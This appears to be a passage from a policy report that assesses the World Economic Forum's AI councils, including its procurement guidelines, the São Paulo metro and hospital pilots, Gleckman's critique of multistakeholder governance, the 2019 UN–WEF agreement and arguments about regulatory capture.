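Independent research has not supplied the missing evidence. *Buying AI* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, reviewed 16 laws, policies and guides, including the 2020 guidelines. It found that together they gave English councils no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for benefit to society, 14 of them related to fairness. The review found the case studies in the 2020 guidelines useful, but criticised the guidelines for not stating explicitly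 that a system's outputs can change as it continues to learn.

*Spending wisely* (2024), a follow-up by the Ada Lovelace Institute, is based on a workshop and interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations. Participants said that the set of guidance was confusing and that buyers often relied on suppliers' claims because suppliers had more expertise. Such buyers would struggle to notice when advice favours a supplier, which makes the vendors' part in writing the toolkit more of a concern. However, both studies concern local government, while the guidelines are aimed mainly at central departments. Neither study measured whether the guidelines changed any buyer's behaviour.

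The two pilots in São Paulo in 2021 come closest to evidence of changed practice. The city's metro wanted to detect worn track using cameras and sensors on its trains and AI to process the images. Track faults had caused 1,840 minutes of disruption over four years, affecting about 460,000 passengers. With help from the Forum's Brazilian affiliate, the metro chose a special procedure for commissioning technology that does not yet exist, and set up an independent board of specialists to assess the risks. The affiliate adapted a Canadian questionnaire on automated decisions to Brazilian law, and the metro published the completed assessment with its call for proposals.

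The metro was the first Brazilian public body to take this step. The national strategy had already recommended it and the method was Canadian, but the Forum's affiliate did the practical work of combining them. It is less clear whether the metro got a better system as a result. When *AI Procurement in a Box* (Langevin, Fassio and Pigot) described the pilot in 2022, the metro was still "preparing to buy".

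The other pilot was at Hospital das Clínicas, Brazil's largest hospital complex, which wanted to connect more than 60 computer systems. It created new departments, trained staff and began building a common data store. The unfinished store had already helped to train a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. These changes are larger than the metro's but harder to attribute to procurement advice, because the hospital was mostly reorganising its own data and developing its own tools. The 2022 paper says that the pilot was meant to document this process. The hospital might well have done the same without the Forum.

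The people who ran the pilots also reported the results. The 2022 paper's two lead authors were a Forum fellow on secondment from São Paulo's state government and a project leader at the Brazilian affiliate, and the heads of the metro and of the hospital's innovation council signed the foreword. The paper lists Bahrain, India and the United Arab Emirates among the places with "pilots and use cases", but Langevin and colleagues, who include both lead authors, mention only workshops in those three countries. Colombia, which the Forum named as a pilot partner in 2020, is missing from both lists.

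The 2022 paper acknowledges that there is too little evidence that public purchasing makes the AI market more ethical. It adds that procurement advice applies to only some of the AI that governments use. In one survey of Brazil's public sector, officials had built at least 33 of the 44 AI tools. To measure future pilots, the paper proposes indicators such as the number of workshops, the amount of media coverage, and the number of guidelines that a buyer applies in a call for proposals. Only the last would measure anything about a purchase, and it would still need to be compared with what the same buyer did before.

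## The charge of corporate agenda-setting and the replies

The Forum's critics say its councils let companies frame a problem before governments have debated it. The charge predates the AI councils and goes back to a plan for reforming international cooperation that the Forum drew up after the 2008 financial crisis.

### The Global Redesign Initiative

In 2009 the Forum began the Global Redesign Initiative, an 18-month project on how international institutions should change. The Global Agenda Councils did much of the work. Gleckman (2016), in *Multi-stakeholder Governance*, puts their number at 40, while a Forum text from the time mentions 76, so perhaps only some contributed proposals. The final report, the Forum's *Everybody's Business* (2010), was about 600 pages long.

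Most of the criticism has focused on a passage proposing a wider system of global cooperation in which intergovernmental institutions would be "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". Companies, campaign groups and willing governments could start work on a problem without waiting for every state to agree, and the UN could recognise the results afterwards. A summary of one chapter, Lawrence's *Building Sustained Economic Growth* (2010), describes the initiative's purpose more modestly, as stimulating thinking and debate.

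Harris Gleckman, a sociologist who once worked at the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, became the plan's most persistent critic. He acknowledged in the Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013) that the report also called for stronger intergovernmental bodies. But he found few concrete proposals for them outside finance and the oceans, and none to change the mandate or improve the finances of a major UN body.

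Companies did not pay for all of this. David Sogge, writing for the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam network of activist scholars, said most of the money came from Qatar. Gleckman (2023), in *Multistakeholderism*, mentions funding from three oil-producing developing countries. He also says the report created the Global Future Councils to carry out its recommendations, but the Forum introduced them six years later, so the connection is looser than he suggests.

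These criticisms, unlike the conspiracy theories about the Forum, concern published documents that anyone can check. Believers in those theories often cite the same critics, so the Transnational Institute has put a disclaimer on its article *Davos and its danger to Democracy*. In it, the institute rejects stories about "globalists" who plan to make everyone eat insects, and says they feed reactionary movements instead of restraining companies. The institute wants more international cooperation, with corporations kept out of public decisions. Its own rhetoric has not always helped, since the article ends by calling the Forum's model "a silent global coup d'etat".

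### Gleckman's objections and the best replies

Gleckman's first concern is who decides which stakeholders count. The sponsor of a multistakeholder group has to choose the kinds of participant, then the organisations, then the people. Gleckman argues that sponsors favour those likely to agree with them and leave out those the outcome may harm. The participants can also define the problem. Campaigners called stones whose sale funded wars in Africa "blood diamonds", but the industry-led Kimberley Process used the term "conflict diamonds".

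Intergovernmental bodies exclude people too. A government speaks for its opponents and minorities with or without their consent, and much of the intergovernmental work on AI takes place in small groups of states. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the core initiatives developed within restricted groups, although these remain open to interested outsiders. A council can also invite a scientist or campaigner whom no government would send. This is a good reply to the view that only states should be heard, but a sponsor should still explain its choices.

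The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Founders of multistakeholder bodies often present the members as speaking for "civil society" or "governments", although those groups did not choose the members, who need not report back to them. Gleckman adds that these bodies have no common rules on publishing agendas, income or conflicts of interest. The Global Agenda Councils did not publish their agendas or explain how they reached their conclusions.

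Defenders can reply that an adviser does not need a mandate if the decision-maker has one. A minister who follows a council's advice must still answer for the result. Gleckman partly accepts this. He objects mainly to governance, in which a group takes over the problem, rather than to consultation, in which it lobbies governments or offers them expertise. Privacy may also help rival powers to talk. The World Economic Forum, which holds one of its three main yearly meetings in China, calls itself a "trusted platform" for dialogue. But ministers can discount self-interested advice only if they know who gave it.

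Gleckman also asks what happens to the legal responsibility of states. International law sets out what governments owe and when they are liable, but a company in a multistakeholder group has no such duties and can quit when it likes, leaving the remaining states to deal with the consequences. In 2023 he named AI as one of the technologies whose leading firms were trying to govern "their" sector with little state involvement. He thought governments were needed to balance the firms' interests against everyone else's.

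The best reply is that states lack the expertise to govern AI alone. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, companies developed nearly 90 per cent of the most notable AI models of 2024. Firms therefore make the important decisions about risk, and officials who write rules without them may regulate the wrong thing. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) goes further and defends voluntary standards as the most promising "second-best" approach, given that ideal governance is out of reach. However, it defends open processes, so its argument suits a standards body that anyone can join better than a council whose members need an invitation. The NYU centre also finds that the current ways of involving companies are not transparent enough for effective oversight.

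Companies have more money, staff and technical skill than most other participants, and more power to hinder decisions they dislike. Gleckman notes that business often appears as many separate interests, such as banks, insurers and manufacturers, while farmers, workers and indigenous peoples are grouped together as "civil society".

The UN is unequal as well, though its voting rules and procedures give small delegations some protection. *Global AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries in the global South cannot take part meaningfully in AI governance because they lack computing power, and that corporations dominate the agenda by choosing the venues that suit them. Excluding companies would not give those countries more computing power, and some weaker participants want companies involved. Most partners in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology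 firms founded in 2016, are civil society organisations. Critics have complained about its closeness to industry, but *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports that many of these organisations seek to work with companies because it improves the technical quality of their own work.

### The 2019 agreement with the UN

On 13 June 2019 the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, and the Forum's president at the time, Børge Brende, signed *The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda*. The four-page agreement covers finance, climate, health, digital cooperation, gender equality and education. On technology, the two sides agreed to advance "global analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance" and to promote public-private partnerships for retraining workers. The only mention of AI is a promise to help integrate it into education. The agreement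 is not legally binding, but it provides for the two organisations' leaders to meet every year and for the secretary-general to be invited to give a keynote speech at Davos.

Gleckman (2019), in *How the United Nations is quietly being turned into a public-private partnership*, objected mainly that the secretary-general had not asked the member states to approve the agreement, though he could have. Gleckman also argued that the agreement replaced goals that states had negotiated with narrower ones that suited business. The UN's goal of "inclusive and equitable quality education", for instance, became education for a changing labour market. This criticism is mostly fair, but Gleckman overstates his case when he writes that the agreement restricts the Forum from giving the UN money. The agreement says only that each side will bear its own costs.

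More than 200 groups, including ActionAid and Friends of the Earth International, then called on the secretary-general to end the partnership. In a letter printed in Common Dreams' *200+ Groups Denounce UN-WEF Agreement That Entrenches Corporate Interests*, they warned that company leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments. The Transnational Institute later counted more than 400 signatories. In the letter, the signatories condemned agribusiness, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, mining and arms manufacturing, but did not mention technology companies. Their protest was about corporate access to the UN in general and did not involve AI.

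The Forum does not appear to have taken over the UN's later work on AI. It created neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is designed to be multistakeholder, according to the NYU centre, so companies can take part in a process that states control. However, the protesters feared private advice, which would leave few traces, and the agreement does not require either side to publish what they discuss.

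### Capture arguments about AI

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI regulation is especially prone to it. The technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions also make governments more likely to want outside advice, including the Forum's.

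The broadest recent study is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026). They listed 27 ways companies can capture AI regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to a summary published by the AI Accountability Lab. The two most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The most frequent justifications included the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

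This is evidence that capture takes many forms, but the study did not try to measure how much of it there is, and a sample of news on laws and summits cannot show what happens in the Forum's councils. Birhane and colleagues also describe how companies fund AI research, sponsor conferences and employ academics who publish under their university's name. A professor on a council may therefore have commercial ties that the printed job title does not reveal.

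No study appears to have examined the AI councils on their own. The closest is *Constructing business authority in global governance* (Calmettes and Pfister, 2025), which examines how profit-seeking companies came to be accepted as leaders in public affairs. It argues that the Forum spreads ideas that make business leadership seem natural, including the multistakeholder model and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, popularised the latter term in a 2016 book, and the Forum then used it in the name of the Centre, the parent body of the Global AI Council. As Schwab presents it, new technology is bound to spread and disrupt society, and governments must adapt in partnership with the companies that lead it. This account leaves little room for governments to steer or slow the technology.

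Calmettes and Pfister show that governments and international organisations adopted Schwab's term. This is good evidence of agenda-setting but weaker evidence of influence over policy, because officials can use a fashionable term to describe existing plans. Their argument also only partly fits the AGI council. In its paper on timelines, the council advises governments to prepare for AGI whenever it arrives, which seems to assume that it will. But the council's papers on loss of control hardly present the technology's owners as safe leaders.

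### Selection, funding and conclusions

The Forum chooses the members of the AI councils, and there is no evidence that companies do. On the 2023–2024 council, it gave companies a third of the listed seats. The charge fits the Global AI Council of 2019 much better, since both its co-chairs had commercial interests in AI. The Forum still has a reason to avoid people its paying members would find unacceptable, and outsiders cannot check whether it avoids them. The 2023–2024 list also gives some support to Gleckman's prediction about who gets left out, because it includes nobody from a trade union, although AI may affect workers more than most other groups.

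Corporate funding is easier to establish, at least for the Forum as a whole. Calmettes and Pfister report that about 100 strategic partners, including the Chinese technology company Huawei, fund the Forum, which calls them "the driving force behind the Forum's programmes". It is unclear how much of this money reaches the councils. A focus on corporate influence alone would miss the role of the United Arab Emirates, which helps to prepare the councils' yearly meeting and supplied the only government official listed on the 2023–2024 council.

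The simplest version of the charge is that corporate money leads to conclusions that suit corporations. This does not fit the AGI council well. Its papers warn of deception and loss of control, as its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, has long done, and a company selling AI agents would be unlikely to commission them. The charge fits much better with the Alliance's reports on business adoption, most of them written with consultancies, and with the procurement toolkit that employees of software vendors helped to write.

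The Transnational Institute claims that multistakeholder groups "rarely, if ever" recommend binding rules that would cost companies money. The Forum's summaries of the AGI council's papers fit this claim, since they mostly recommend transparency, coordination and planning. The full proposal for a global governance framework may include something stricter. Experts who have to agree on a text may also settle for mild remedies without any pressure from business.

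The other argument is that warnings about AI can serve companies. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that technology firms often call for regulation and then shape it to keep out competitors, and so "convert public fears into private moats". Costly safety rules could keep out competitors whatever the motives of the people who proposed them. An alarming paper is therefore not proof of independence from industry. This does not make Bengio a spokesman for industry, and the warnings may be right even if some companies benefit from them.

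Bengio's presence may also help the Forum by adding to its prestige. *Constructing business authority in global governance* describes how eminent guests do this, and how the Forum's business partners then share the prestige. A scientist who criticises the industry could add more prestige than one who praises it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites warnings about "participation-washing", in which a process looks inclusive but leaves power where it was. In the council's case this is a risk more than a finding, because the council has little power to share.

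### Whom the Forum answers to

None of this answers the objection about accountability, which would apply even if every paper were correct. If the AGI council gave bad advice, only the Forum could replace its members. No government, university or electorate could, so it matters who controls the Forum.

Around the time of the 2016 Davos meeting, the Transnational Institute found that half of the 24 members of the Forum's board of trustees were company executives, and two-thirds had been executives at some point. One member came from civil society, and none came from a trade union or from Africa. The board has changed since then, but business has remained prominent in the Forum's leadership. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* opens with a statement by two interim co-chairs, Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company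 Roche. They wrote that the Forum had to earn trust "every day through integrity, outcomes and clarity of purpose". Their positions do not show that either man influenced the AI councils, but governments and the public had no vote on who led the Forum.

A private foundation does not have to be run democratically, and think tanks also publish advice on AI without consulting voters. Few think tanks, however, have a partnership agreement with the UN or have helped write a government's guidelines, as the Forum has. The usual safeguard for expert advice is disclosure, which would take the Forum little effort. The UN published the names and biographies of the members of its advisory body on AI, so outsiders can look up their other posts, which they cannot do for the AGI council's unnamed members.
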